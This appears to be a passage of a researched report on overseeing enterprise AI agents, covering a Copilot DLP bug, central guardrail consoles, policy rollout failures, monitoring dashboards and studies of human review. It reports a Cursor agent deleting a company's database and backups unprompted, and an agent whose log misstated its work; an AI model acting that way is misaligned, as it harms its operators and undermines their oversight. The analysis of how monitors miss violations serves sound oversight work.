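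Purview can send an alert when a DLP rule blocks something. But if Copilot doesn't apply the rule to an email, there is presumably no match to trigger an alert, so the administrator gets none, just as in a week when nobody asked about anything confidential. An early preview of the control had no alerts or audit records, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) could confirm that the control worked only by testing it.

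Microsoft has since improved the message employees see when a rule blocks content. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that a company can now add its own compliance link to it. This may reduce helpdesk calls, but employees get no message when the rule fails and Copilot answers anyway.

On 12 February, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum how vulnerable the protections were if a code issue could undo them (Banerjee, 2026, *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*). A volunteer moderator replied that "nothing can protect your data from code changes" and that this applies to any online service. Freestone proposes putting a separate control, such as his employer's, between the AI and the data. He doesn't explain how an outside product could do this when Microsoft runs both Copilot and the mailbox. His claim that organisations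 "had no independent way to know" about the fault also goes too far, because customers found it before Microsoft announced it and a company can deliberately look for such faults.

### A test email in every folder

Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, advises companies to test how Copilot handles confidential emails and documents. After the fix, Redmond sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content, which is what a user should see when the rule works.

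Redmond ran his test once. A compliance officer could turn it into a recurring check:

1. Set up a test account that the rule covers. Put a labelled email in each mail folder, containing a harmless invented fact that appears nowhere else, such as the colour of Project Heron's office door.
2. Add an unlabelled email to each folder with a different invented fact.
3. Ask Copilot about every fact each morning, and again four hours after any change to the rule.

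The unlabelled emails show whether Copilot is searching the folder at all. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) gets a similar baseline for files by asking a question before the rule exists and again once it is in force. With both kinds of email in place, the officer can interpret each folder's results as follows.

| Fact from the labelled email | Fact from the unlabelled email | Likely meaning |
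|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Given | The rule works in this folder |
| Given | Given or withheld | The rule is not working in this folder |
| Withheld | Withheld | The test is inconclusive, because Copilot may not have searched the folder |

She has to send the Sent Items email to a different account, because otherwise a copy lands in the test account's inbox and she can't tell which folder Copilot used. She also has to ignore citations, since Copilot may list a labelled email as a source even when the rule works. For the same reason, the door's colour should not appear in the subject line.

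Copilot's answers vary, so one answer that leaves out the fact is weak evidence that the rule works. If a broken rule let the fact through in half of the answers, asking once would miss the fault half the time. Asking three times would miss it one time in eight, assuming the answers were independent.

A daily test would probably have exposed the fault within a day of its reaching the company. If the fault began on 21 January, even a weekly test would have found it by 28 January, six days before the advisory. Later, when Microsoft's updates described a fix that was still rolling out, the test would have helped a company tell whether the fix had reached its own mailboxes. The company could, for instance, have switched Copilot off for its legal department until the test passed several days in a row.

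A test that used only the inbox, where many people would think to look, would have passed throughout. A tester also has to think of checking Sent Items and Drafts. Redmond wonders how Microsoft itself missed Sent Items, since confidential messages routinely end up there.

Even a test of every folder would not have shown how many real emails Copilot had summarised. To find that number, an administrator would have to search the stored prompts and responses, and those records can be incomplete. The test also can't find confidential emails that nobody labelled. A single test account may not represent the whole company, particularly while a fix is being rolled out in stages. Copilot may also have used real emails by the time the test fails.

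### Other settings that covered less than they seemed to

Microsoft's notices to administrators describe several more cases in which a setting did not work as expected. These cases don't show that Microsoft is worse than its competitors, because a company that publishes detailed notices also leaves more evidence of such problems. The "Needs approval" setting that Michael and Roesner tested in Claude had a similar problem.

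The clearest case concerns Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Administrators can write data policies that limit which services and data these agents may connect to. Until early 2025, these policies had no effect on agents by default, because enforcement was set to "Disabled" and Microsoft ran no checks on published agents. Microsoft's notice about the change, *Copilot Studio*, describes how an administrator first created the policy in the admin console, and then somebody had to turn on enforcement with PowerShell, a tool for typing commands.

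This was documented behaviour rather than a bug, but it meant that operators who don't write code could create a policy in the console without being able to make it take effect. They couldn't easily check its status either, because that took another PowerShell command, according to Microsoft's *Configure data loss prevention policies for copilots*. Microsoft phased in enforcement for all customers in January and February 2025, starting with a "soft" setting that showed errors to people who built or updated agents but didn't immediately block agents already in use. It also stopped letting companies exempt particular agents. Microsoft now says enforcement is in effect for every customer.

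The label rule for Copilot had gaps even when it worked as designed. Microsoft acknowledged that, during the preview, Copilot Chat would refuse to summarise a labelled document, but Copilot would summarise the same document if the user opened it and asked there. The rule also covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that the rule would apply to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stores them, starting in mid-April 2026. Test emails would not have revealed either gap, so a company would also have needed labelled test documents, stored in different places and opened in each program.

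A setting's effect can also change after an operator has chosen it. Administrators can disable Copilot's agents for their organisation, but Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025) announced that, from 15 December 2025, two of Microsoft's own agents would remain available to everyone with a Copilot licence even if an administrator had disabled agents. Microsoft gave about a month's notice and asked administrators to review their access controls. An operator who missed the notice could have kept believing that her staff had no agents. Microsoft's tests would not flag this as a fault, because the software does what Microsoft now intends. The operator would find out only by logging in as an ordinary employee and trying to start an agent.

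## Policy changes that reach every system at once

A company with fifty agents, each with its own settings, has to make every policy change fifty times and can easily miss an agent. Software companies therefore sell central guardrails, which an administrator sets once for all the agents. UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, released its version as a public preview on 21 May 2026. According to UiPath's *May 2026* (2026), a central guardrail covers every call that the selected products make to a language model, without anyone having to reconfigure individual agents.

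The preview has four types of guardrail, which check for harmful content, personal data, attempts to override an agent's instructions, and intellectual property violations. None of them can cap a refund, which needs a separate guardrail on the individual agent's tool. According to UiPath's *Settings for AI Trust Layer Policies*, an administrator picks the products, saves the settings and selects "Submit". The change takes effect after about five minutes wherever the company has deployed the policy.

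OutSystems, whose customers build applications and agents with little code, lets administrators set guardrails separately for development, testing and production. Each set applies to every agent at that stage, and developers can't switch it off. OutSystems' *New agent guardrail policies* (2026) added company-wide bans on topics described in plain language, filters for particular words, and patterns that recognise data such as booking codes.

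### How two layers of rules combine

The team that builds an agent usually adds its own rules, which may differ from the administrator's. When they do, OutSystems applies the stricter setting. For example, if the airline's administrator requires every agent to mask personal data, the refund team can choose "Block" for its own agent but not "Log", which would only record that the data appeared.

Similarly, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes how a company can enforce one guardrail on every model call its accounts make through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models. Individual applications can add their own guardrails. If both layers contain the same control, the more restrictive version applies, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*.

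UiPath instead lets narrower policies override broader ones. A user's policy overrides her group's, which overrides the policy for the whole tenant (a workspace, of which a company can have several), according to UiPath's *Deploy Governance Policies*. An administrator can also select "No Policy" to exempt a user from governance for a product, whatever the tenant's policy requires.

Both methods cause trouble in ordinary use. If the airline bans competitors' names in OutSystems, its rebooking agent can't tell a stranded passenter which other airline will fly her home. The rebooking team can't loosen the ban, so the administrator would have to lift it for every agent. With UiPath, the administrator could give one group a different policy. But if she exempts a colleague for a week of testing and forgets to end the exemption, the tenant's policy will still appear to cover everyone, even though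 it doesn't apply to that colleague.

The stricter setting isn't always obvious. ServiceNow, another supplier of business software, warns that its severity setting is counterintuitive because "High" catches only the most extreme content, while "Low" catches even mildly offensive language. UiPath's thresholds for harmful content also let more through at higher values. An administrator who chooses the highest value to be safe would weaken the guardrail for every agent it covers.

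An operator needs to see the combined rules to check the result. OutSystems shows the merged settings in the diagnostics for an agent's run, and UiPath lets administrators view the policies that apply to a user in order of priority.

### The case for skipping the software release

Suppose customers discover that the airline's agent promises compensation to anyone who mentions a lawyer. If the rules are in the agent's code, an engineer has to change it, test it and release a new version. With a central console, the policy owner could ban such promises herself within minutes. Galileo (2026), which sells software for monitoring agents, claims that its free Agent Control lets companies update policies in real time without taking agents offline. Galileo gives no measurements, but the advantage is plausible for any rule that the console already supports.

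Central rules also separate the people who build an agent from those who control it. A developer with a deadline may be tempted to relax a guardrail that keeps blocking her agent's replies, but OutSystems prevents her from doing so.

However, this separation doesn't protect the company from the administrator's mistakes. A developer's change to one agent may go through code review, automated tests and a gradual release, while an administrator can change the rules for all the agents in one afternoon. The effects can also be hard to foresee. In UiPath's console, switching off Google's Gemini models also disables Context Grounding, the feature that agents use to look things up in company documents, across all products. This applies even if the customer has connected another supplier's model to write the answers. A compliance officer who bans Gemini over a privacy concern could therefore cut the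 refund agent off from the airline's refund terms.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud, which rents out computing services, suffered a worldwide outage after a change to its policy data. This infrastructure failure involved no AI agent, but it is relevant because Google had released its new code in stages, while the policy data that triggered the fault reached every region within seconds. Ventrata, a company whose web checkout depends on Google, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

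Google's Service Control program checks that each incoming request is authorised and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. Every region has its own copy of the program and its own policy database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies policy data between these databases almost instantly.

On 29 May, Google added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region, so that a fault would show up in one region before it reached the others. But the faulty part of the code ran only if a policy triggered it, and no policy did yet. The code therefore reached every region without that part having run.

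Two weeks later, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases. The new code couldn't handle them, so Service Control crashed in every region at once. It restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

| Time since the crashes began | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Google's engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| About 25 minutes | A switch to turn off the faulty check was ready to roll out |
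| 40 minutes | The switch was in place everywhere, and smaller regions were recovering |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovered in us-central1, a large US region |
| About 7½ hours | The last affected product recovered |

The last two rows show why accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), from the outage-tracking site Pingoru, includes Google's preliminary report, which put the main incident at three hours. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* gives an end time of 6:18 p.m. Pacific, when the last product, a service for running AI models, was working again.

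Google had built the off switch when it released the code, but still needed 40 minutes to undo a change that had spread in seconds. Recovery in us-central1 took longer because the copies of Service Control all queried the policy database at once as they restarted, which overloaded it. Google had not programmed them to wait for random intervals before trying again.

The outage also took down Google's status page, and some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Ventrata told its customers about a problem roughly 20 minutes before Google posted its first notice. A company that runs its agents and its monitoring dashboard on the same platform could likewise be unable to monitor its agents during an outage.

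Google immediately froze changes to Service Control and manual policy updates. In the full report, published the next day, it promised to spread policy data slowly enough to detect problems, and to keep new code switched off until engineers enable it in stages. It also promised that Service Control would "fail open", letting requests through if a check breaks.

Failing open, which means allowing requests when the check itself fails, suits a quota better than a refund check, but an airline wouldn't want to refuse every refund for three hours either. It would often be better for the software to reject a policy it can't read and keep applying the last version that worked.

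Google's engineers noticed the fault within two minutes because requests were failing worldwide. A fault in an agent's policy can be much harder to notice, for example if a console treats a blank refund limit as no limit. Google's preliminary report attributes the outage to an automated update, so the outage probably doesn't show how often people leave fields blank in a console.

A small mistake in a central guardrail can also cause an obvious failure. daily.dev, summarising an AWS post about Bedrock's guardrails, reports that an incorrect guardrail identifier can block access to models entirely. An administrator who mistypes the identifier could stop every agent in the company. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* says that enforcing a guardrail affects all callers who lack permission to use it, so the administrator would also need to check those permissions before switching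 it on.

### Testing and reversing a policy change

Several products let administrators prepare or test a policy change before it reaches every agent, but they support different parts of a staged release.

| | UiPath central guardrails | OutSystems mandatory guardrails | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a change before it applies | Create a new policy and deploy it later | Change the development or test settings first | Bedrock can enforce a chosen version of a guardrail |
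| Trying it on a small group | Deploy the policy to one group of users | Separate test stage; no trial on part of production described | Enforce the guardrail in one account first |
| Comparing verdicts before and after | None described | None described, though "Log" can show what a guardrail detects | AgentCore's log-only mode records what a new rule would decide |
| Going back | Redeploy the old policy, if the company kept it | None described | Presumably, select the earlier guardrail version |

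Neither UiPath's instructions nor OutSystems' announcements describe a second approver for changes to central guardrails. UiPath lets administrators require a human approval point in agents, and then blocks developers from publishing agents without one, but the administrator who sets that requirement can apparently submit her own policy changes alone. UiPath's *October 2025* (2025) announced that the console's activity would appear in the company's audit logs, which can help establish who made a bad change but won't prevent it. A company can arrange its own second review, but somebody in a hurry can skip it if the software doesn't enforce it.

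An administrator who tests a new guardrail on one group in UiPath should also put the existing guardrails in the trial policy. The group's policy replaces the tenant's, so a trial policy with only the new guardrail would leave the group without them.

The trial group also has to use the part of the policy that changed. Google's region-by-region release missed the fault because nobody had triggered the new check. If the airline tries a new $500 refund limit on a team that handles lost luggage, the limit may never apply. OutSystems' test stage has the same weakness if the test conversations don't include the odd things that real customers write.

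AWS's Greenlight shows which recorded tool calls a proposed change would block. Similarly, a central console could run last week's requests through the old and new rules and list only those with a different outcome. If the outcome changed for 40 out of 10,000 requests, a support manager could read all 40. This requires records of past requests. UiPath's audit record leaves out prompts and replies unless an administrator has chosen to save them, and nobody can recover unsaved ones later. UiPath does keep separate traces of runs for 90 days by default.

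Deleting a tenant-level UiPath policy leaves the tenant with no policy, according to UiPath's *Manage Policies*. An administrator who deletes a policy to undo one faulty guardrail therefore also removes all the others in it. If she restores the old version instead, the five-minute delay applies again. An airline that handles 1,200 refund requests an hour would process about 100 under the bad policy during that delay, and restoring the old version wouldn't recover money already paid.

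These precautions take time, which weakens the argument that central rules are useful in an emergency. A company could prepare and test a few emergency changes in advance, such as stopping all refunds. During an emergency, the policy owner could apply one immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. A new rule written during the emergency is more likely to contain a mistake, so it should apply to one agent first unless any delay would be too harmful.

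### When engineers rename a tool's field

A rule can also stop working even though nobody has changed it. Suppose engineers add a field for cancellation fees to the airline's refund tool and, to avoid confusion, rename the existing `amount` field to `refund_amount`. The tool works as before, but the company's refund rule still refers to `amount`.

In AgentCore, Cedar rules refer to a tool's input fields by the names in the tool's description. A company could write a $500 refund limit in either of two ways:

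- **As a permission.** One rule permits refunds if `amount` is less than 500.
- **As a prohibition.** One rule permits all refunds, and a second forbids them if `amount` is 500 or more.

Before the change, both versions give the same verdicts. Afterwards, the request contains no `amount`, so Cedar can't evaluate either version's condition and skips the rule that contains it. The version that checks the amount in a `permit` rule now denies requests it should allow, because Cedar denies by default, while the version that checks it in a `forbid` rule allows requests it should block.

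| Refund requested | Before the renaming, either version | After it, with the permission | After it, with the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| $5,000 | Deny | Deny | Allow |

If the permission stops working, the agent refuses every refund, and the support manager will hear about it within the hour. If the prohibition stops working, the permission still allows all refunds and nothing enforces the limit. The airline may not notice until somebody checks the accounts.

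AgentCore's validation can detect this kind of mismatch when someone creates or edits a rule. In an AWS example, a rule fails because it names an action that doesn't exist, and a rule with an outdated field name should fail for the same reason. But the airline's rule passed this check when the field was still called `amount`. It is unclear whether AgentCore rechecks existing rules when an engineer changes a tool.

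Whoever submits a rule can choose to ignore the check's findings. AWS's *UpdatePolicy* recommends the strict setting, which rejects an update if the check finds a problem, but a lenient setting lets the update through. The worked example in Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* uses the lenient one. That can be reasonable in a demonstration, but an engineer who copies the command into a live system would copy the setting too. After changing a tool, engineers could resubmit the rules that mention it, unchanged, under the strict setting, which should expose any that still use its old name.

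UiPath's central guardrails check the text of model calls and don't refer to tool fields, so renaming a field wouldn't break them. Its guardrails on individual tools do refer to fields, so renaming one could break them. After a run, UiPath's trace shows which guardrails it applied or skipped. Someone reading the trace might notice the problem, but it is unclear how a guardrail with a missing field would appear there.

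OutSystems' data patterns can go out of date in a similar way. If an administrator writes a pattern for six-character booking codes and the airline moves to seven, the guardrail may stop masking the new codes. OutSystems logs every intervention with the rule that caused it, but a pattern that no longer matches produces no log entries, much like the rule that Copilot failed to apply.

The airline could more cautiously forbid every refund unless the request contains an `amount` and that amount is below 500. Renaming the field would then block all refunds, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. A policy owner who can't read Cedar can still ask for this by specifying what should happen if the amount is missing.

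She could also ask the engineers to attempt a $40 refund and a $5,000 refund in a test account whenever they change the tool. Only the $40 refund should go through. The engineers have to make these requests through the updated tool, because a saved copy of an old request would still contain `amount` and pass the test even though the live rule no longer worked.

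## What agent dashboards show in Microsoft Agent 365 and GitLab

After the airline's engineers renamed a field in its refund tool, the agent could pay a customer $5,000 even though the policy console still showed the $500 limit as on. An operator might notice such a payment on a separate monitoring dashboard. Microsoft sells one called Agent 365. GitLab, a platform where software teams store and review code, offers one for coding agents in beta.

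The refund has to get through several steps before anybody can act on it.

| Step | What happens to the $5,000 refund |
|---|---|
| Identity | The software ties the tool call to one agent and, if possible, to a person |
| Event record | It saves the time, the tool, the inputs and the result |
| Inventory | The agent appears in a list with its owner and permissions |
| Summary | The call adds one to a total |
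| Alert | If a rule or detector flags the call, somebody gets a message |
| Response | A person investigates, blocks the agent or tries to recover the money |

According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, an agent normally runs under a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. GitLab records that account as the author of each event and puts the name of the employee who started the session in a separate details field. An auditor who searches by author would find the service account and might conclude that nobody was responsible.

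For the second step, GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists 11 types of event, such as the start of a session, a tool call, and the tool's reply or failure. A reader can therefore tell an attempted action from a completed one, the distinction that mattered for AWS's spending caps. But none of the 11 types marks an action as breaking a rule. If the airline kept records like these, the entries for a $5,000 refund and a $40 refund would differ only in the amount.

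### Released functions and previews in Agent 365

Microsoft made Agent 365 generally available on 1 May 2026. It costs $15 per user per month, or comes as part of a larger subscription. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes what administrators could do with it at launch, mostly from the web console where they already manage Microsoft 365.

| | Released on 1 May 2026 | In preview on that date |
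|---|---|---|
| See | Totals for agents, active users and running time; errors and risk flags; a page for each agent; a map of how agents connect | Agents on AWS and Google Cloud; OpenClaw agents on Windows computers |
| Investigate | Search and preserve agents' conversations, and review the documents they used | Search agents' logs for threats and risky settings |
| Act | Approve, publish, block, delete or reassign an agent; limit who can use it; allow or block tools across the organisation | Stop a suspicious tool call as it happens; block OpenClaw on company devices |

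Previews come without the service guarantees of a finished product, according to itelio's *Microsoft Agent 365 becomes generally available (GA)*, a reprint of Microsoft's notice to customers. Microsoft's launch announcement lists agents that work in the background with their own credentials as generally available. Pozin and Baroudi, writing on the same day, list one of the main controls for these agents, Conditional Access, as a preview. Conditional Access decides whether an agent may reach a resource based on the current risk. A released agent type can depend on controls that are still in preview, and buyers therefore need to check the status of each control.

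Much of the overview page shows activity. An administrator can see how many agents the company has, how many people use them, how long they run and whether use is growing. None of these numbers shows whether an action was safe. If the refund agent overpaid 30 customers, its sessions would look the same as on any other busy day. The page also highlights agents with exceptions, such as errors in a conversation, but an excessive refund that goes through produces no error.

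The risk flags come closer to a judgement. They draw on Microsoft's security products, which check for signs such as a compromised identity or an agent that exposes sensitive data. An overpaid refund involves neither, so somebody would have to define it as a violation, in Agent 365 or in another system that stores the airline's limit, before it could be flagged.

Microsoft is also extending the dashboard to team managers. According to itelio's *(Updated) Copilot Analytics*, another reprinted notice, it will help them understand how their teams adopt and use agents. The manager of the refund team may be the person most likely to recognise a wrong payment, but an adoption chart doesn't show her the payments.

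An administrator who finds a problem can block the agent quickly, but this also stops every proper refund. Blocking a tool affects other agents that use it. Pozin and Baroudi mention rules that could block risky agents automatically, but the first standard rules only install Microsoft's own agents and find new owners for agents that have lost theirs, so at launch somebody still had to read the flag and decide what to do. It is unclear whether blocking an agent interrupts a task it has already started.

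### Agents missing from the inventory

The registry, Agent 365's list of agents, has only partial records for some agents, because the information about an agent depends on where and how somebody built and registered it. Pozin and Baroudi acknowledge this in a footnote, although they claim that the registry gives IT and security teams a full view, "eliminating blind spots".

Microsoft's documentation lists three groups of agents in the registry: those with a Microsoft agent identity, those the company registers itself, and shadow agents, which staff use without the IT department's approval. Agents that partners such as Zendesk have prepared for Agent 365 appear in the registry without integration work by the customer. To list agents built on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, an administrator has to connect the other platform through a function called registry sync. Microsoft (2026) planned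 to move this function from preview to general release in July 2026.

The first action Pozin and Baroudi described for these outside agents was deletion, which works only where the other platform supports it. The launch announcement promised that administrators would "soon" be able to start and stop them. Until then, an administrator who wanted to pause a refund agent on Bedrock while she checked a complaint would have had to ask the engineers who run it.

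Microsoft's search for shadow agents initially covered only OpenClaw on Windows devices. Microsoft planned to add other products, including Claude Code. Until it does, a company whose programmers are running dozens of Claude Code agents on Macs could see an empty shadow agents page.

An agent can also disappear from the inventory. Microsoft replaced the interface developers used to register agents, and itelio's *(Updated) Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* warns that they have to register those agents again through the new one. If nobody re-registers the refund agent, it will presumably keep paying refunds but no longer appear in the inventory.

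### GitLab's dashboard and its command-line setup

GitLab's AI Governance Dashboard opens with three tiles showing the number of agents that ran, sessions they started and tool calls they made. Below them, cards show which projects have the most agent activity and which developers are responsible for it. GitLab suggests using these to check whether developers rely on approved agents and to decide which projects need a closer look.

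For GitLab's own agents, an administrator can also open a single session to see the developer's prompt, the tools the agent called, the model it used, and the project it changed. She can download a copy that nobody can alter, or send the events to the company's security monitoring system. These records give an auditor far better evidence than the tiles do.

Suppose one of these agents had renamed the airline's refund field. The tiles would show one more session and a few more tool calls. The session itself would contain a sensible request to avoid confusion between refunds and fees, followed by a clean edit. Every entry would be accurate, but a compliance officer who read them all wouldn't learn that the refund limit had stopped working unless she knew that a rule in another system depended on the old name.

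Before any of this appears on her screen, other people have to do some work:

- **Recording outside agents.** Claude Code, Cursor and Codex run on developers' own computers. Somebody has to type `glab govern setup` to record Claude Code, and add an option to include Cursor and Codex.
- **Forwarding events.** Some companies run their own AI gateway, the server that passes requests between GitLab and the language models. An engineer has to configure it to forward events, or the dashboard records none.
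- **Storing events.** GitLab doesn't store these events by default, so an owner or security manager has to switch storage on. Events can still stream to another system without it.
- **Giving access.** The compliance officer needs either the Owner role, which carries wide powers over the company's code, or a custom role that an owner creates for her.

The setup command also depends on the person running it. GitLab's engineers say an early version prompted for permission to install the recording software and cancelled the setup if the person refused. A second command, `glab govern doctor`, confirms that recording works. An operator who doesn't use the command line has to rely on an engineer to report the result.

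GitLab's announcement presents its own agents and outside agents together. But according to GitLab's engineering record *Scope AI Governance dashboard filters to DAP for the limited beta*, the beta in version 19.4 covers only GitLab's own agents, and outside agents are scheduled for 19.5. A compliance officer using 19.4 who had read only the announcement could assume that the dashboard's total covered every agent at their company.

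According to the same record, GitLab's engineers fixed a fault in which the filter at the top of the page didn't apply to two of the cards. If an administrator chose to see only GitLab's agents, the tiles showed only those agents, but the lists of developers and projects still covered every agent. She might have questioned a team about its use of GitLab's agents when the team had used only Claude Code. The underlying events and the numbers on the tiles were correct, so she could have found the mistake only by noticing that the lists didn't add up to the totals.

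Viewing agent activity and changing the rules for agents also require different permissions. GitLab lets an owner decide whether its agents may use a tool freely or must ask first. By default, they can read without asking but need approval to write or delete. Only owners of the top-level group can change these rules for the whole group. A compliance officer with a custom role for viewing agent activity could find a dangerous pattern but would still need an owner to tighten the rule.

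### A 30-minute wait and a nine-second deletion

GitLab's background job sends Cursor and Codex sessions every 30 minutes, so an action can wait almost half an hour to be sent. The average wait is 15 minutes if actions are spread evenly.

In April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and then its backups. Founder Jer Crane said this took nine seconds, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). He said the agent had been doing a routine task, decided on its own to fix a problem by deleting the database, and never asked for confirmation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* adds that the agent needed only one request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

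A dashboard that updates on GitLab's schedule could have shown the deletion half an hour late, a delay 200 times as long as the deletion itself. The deletion might also have shown up only as one more tool call in the total.

Faster reporting would not have saved the PocketOS database, though, because nobody can read an alert and block an agent within nine seconds. Summer Yue was watching her agent's deletions as they happened and still had to run to her computer to stop it. Only a check before the action, such as a forced confirmation or a ban on deleting backups, could have prevented the loss.

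Delay matters more when an agent repeats a smaller mistake. If the airline handles 1,200 refund requests an hour and its records arrive every 30 minutes, the agent could process 600 requests under a broken rule before the first one appears on the screen. With live records, somebody might stop it after 20 or 30. An operator should check how old the newest entry is, which may differ between agents on the same page. GitLab lists the 30-minute interval for Cursor and Codex but not for Claude Code.

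### Sessions that leave no record

Some agent activity never reaches the monitoring software. Endor Labs, which sells software for governing coding agents, acknowledges in *Agent governance* that an unresolved fault prevents its software from monitoring or governing sessions of one agent product, and that "the failure is silent". It advises customers to use a different product for work that needs governance. It receives only certain kinds of events from some other products.

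GitLab also keeps incomplete records for some of its automated processes, storing the time, the model and the tool names but no prompts, replies or tool content. From such a record, an auditor could tell that the refund agent called the refund tool at 14:05 but not how much it paid. A company legally required to keep logs has to find out beforehand which kind of record it will get.

A copy that nobody can alter protects only what the system recorded, so it doesn't help with either gap. On the dashboard, a session the system never recorded looks the same as one that never took place. Similarly, Copilot's failure to apply a rule produced no alert.

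A compliance officer can check for such gaps much as she would test Copilot with labelled emails. Every Monday, she could ask one developer for each agent product to run a harmless task, such as adding a dated line to a test file, and then check that each session appears with the right name, tool and time. If the Codex session is missing after an hour, she can't rely on a low count for Codex. The developers would have to run the test on several computers, because some may be configured incorrectly even if one is set up properly.

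### One real alert in twelve

Another problem with complete records is that nobody can read all of them. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 20 of these break a rule. A detector that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other actions would flag 18 violations and about 200 harmless actions each day.

The detector flags 18 of the 20 violations, so the operator gets no alert for the other two. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,980 harmless actions, or about 200, so she gets around 218 alerts and only one in twelve is real. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take her almost 11 hours.

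The next table changes the detector but keeps the same 10,000 actions and 20 violations.

| Violations caught | Harmless actions flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 18 | About 200 | 1 in 12 |
| 100% | 2% | 20 | About 200 | 1 in 11 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 18 | About 20 | Almost half |
| 60% | 0.2% | 12 | About 20 | 3 in 8 |

Catching every violation barely helps the operator, because harmless actions outnumber violations by about 500 to one. Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes the work manageable. But a detector that flags fewer actions usually misses more violations, as in the last row, where eight a day go unnoticed. Missing that many might be acceptable for rude replies but not for payments to the wrong account.

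Real detectors can be much worse than this one. In the test by Feng, Ding and colleagues, the checker DynaGuard-8B wrongly flagged about 45% of the compliant cases. At that rate, the company would get roughly 4,500 false alerts a day and about 15 real ones. Those test cases were probably harder than routine office work. Even so, a vendor's claim of 90% detection is of little use without the false-alarm rate and the number of actions a day.

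False alerts also tend to share causes. If 150 of the 200 came from the same nightly price update, one exception would remove them. The exception should cover only that tool, agent and hour, because real violations it covers won't raise alerts either.

### How well people find faults in an agent's work

Several studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt the alert calculation's assumption that the operator recognises a real violation when she opens an alert. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents. The agent searched websites, and participants could check its trace, a step-by-step record with screenshots.

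In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained two. An agent's log of its own work can be wrong, so a dashboard should take the amount of a refund from the payment system where it can.

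The second study compared ways to summarise a trace. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flow chart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flow chart makes the process look tidy while hiding a mistake within a step.

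For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence in the trace. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the standard display for four and the new interface for the other four. Accuracy was 72.9% with the standard display and 77.1% with the new interface, a difference the researchers don't consider meaningful.

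The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one didn't help them find more errors. The small gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. Participants who rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The new display put a green check mark next to each requirement that the agent claimed in its trace to have met, even if the claim was false, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks contributed to the confidence.

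In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with some knowledge of Python supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 cases with results (39%).

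In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code in at least one way beyond the required check, but these extra checks were often not useful. In 40 cases they examined something relevant to the task, in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the fault, and in 30 they recognised the fault. One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work would probably not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

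Participants who missed a fault rarely suspected they had. In 34 of 43 such cases (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a hidden fault came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had seen one correct result in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because the second group had only six people. If it holds, an operator's attention may fade soon after an incident, even if she means to stay alert.

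Neither group of participants closely resembled the operators who use these dashboards. They were technology workers or people who could program, and none had a queue of alerts from many agents, though those in the first aquarium study ran three tasks at once. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites 17 interviews with developers. They also had technical backgrounds, but their work was closer to everyday supervision, and they described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews.

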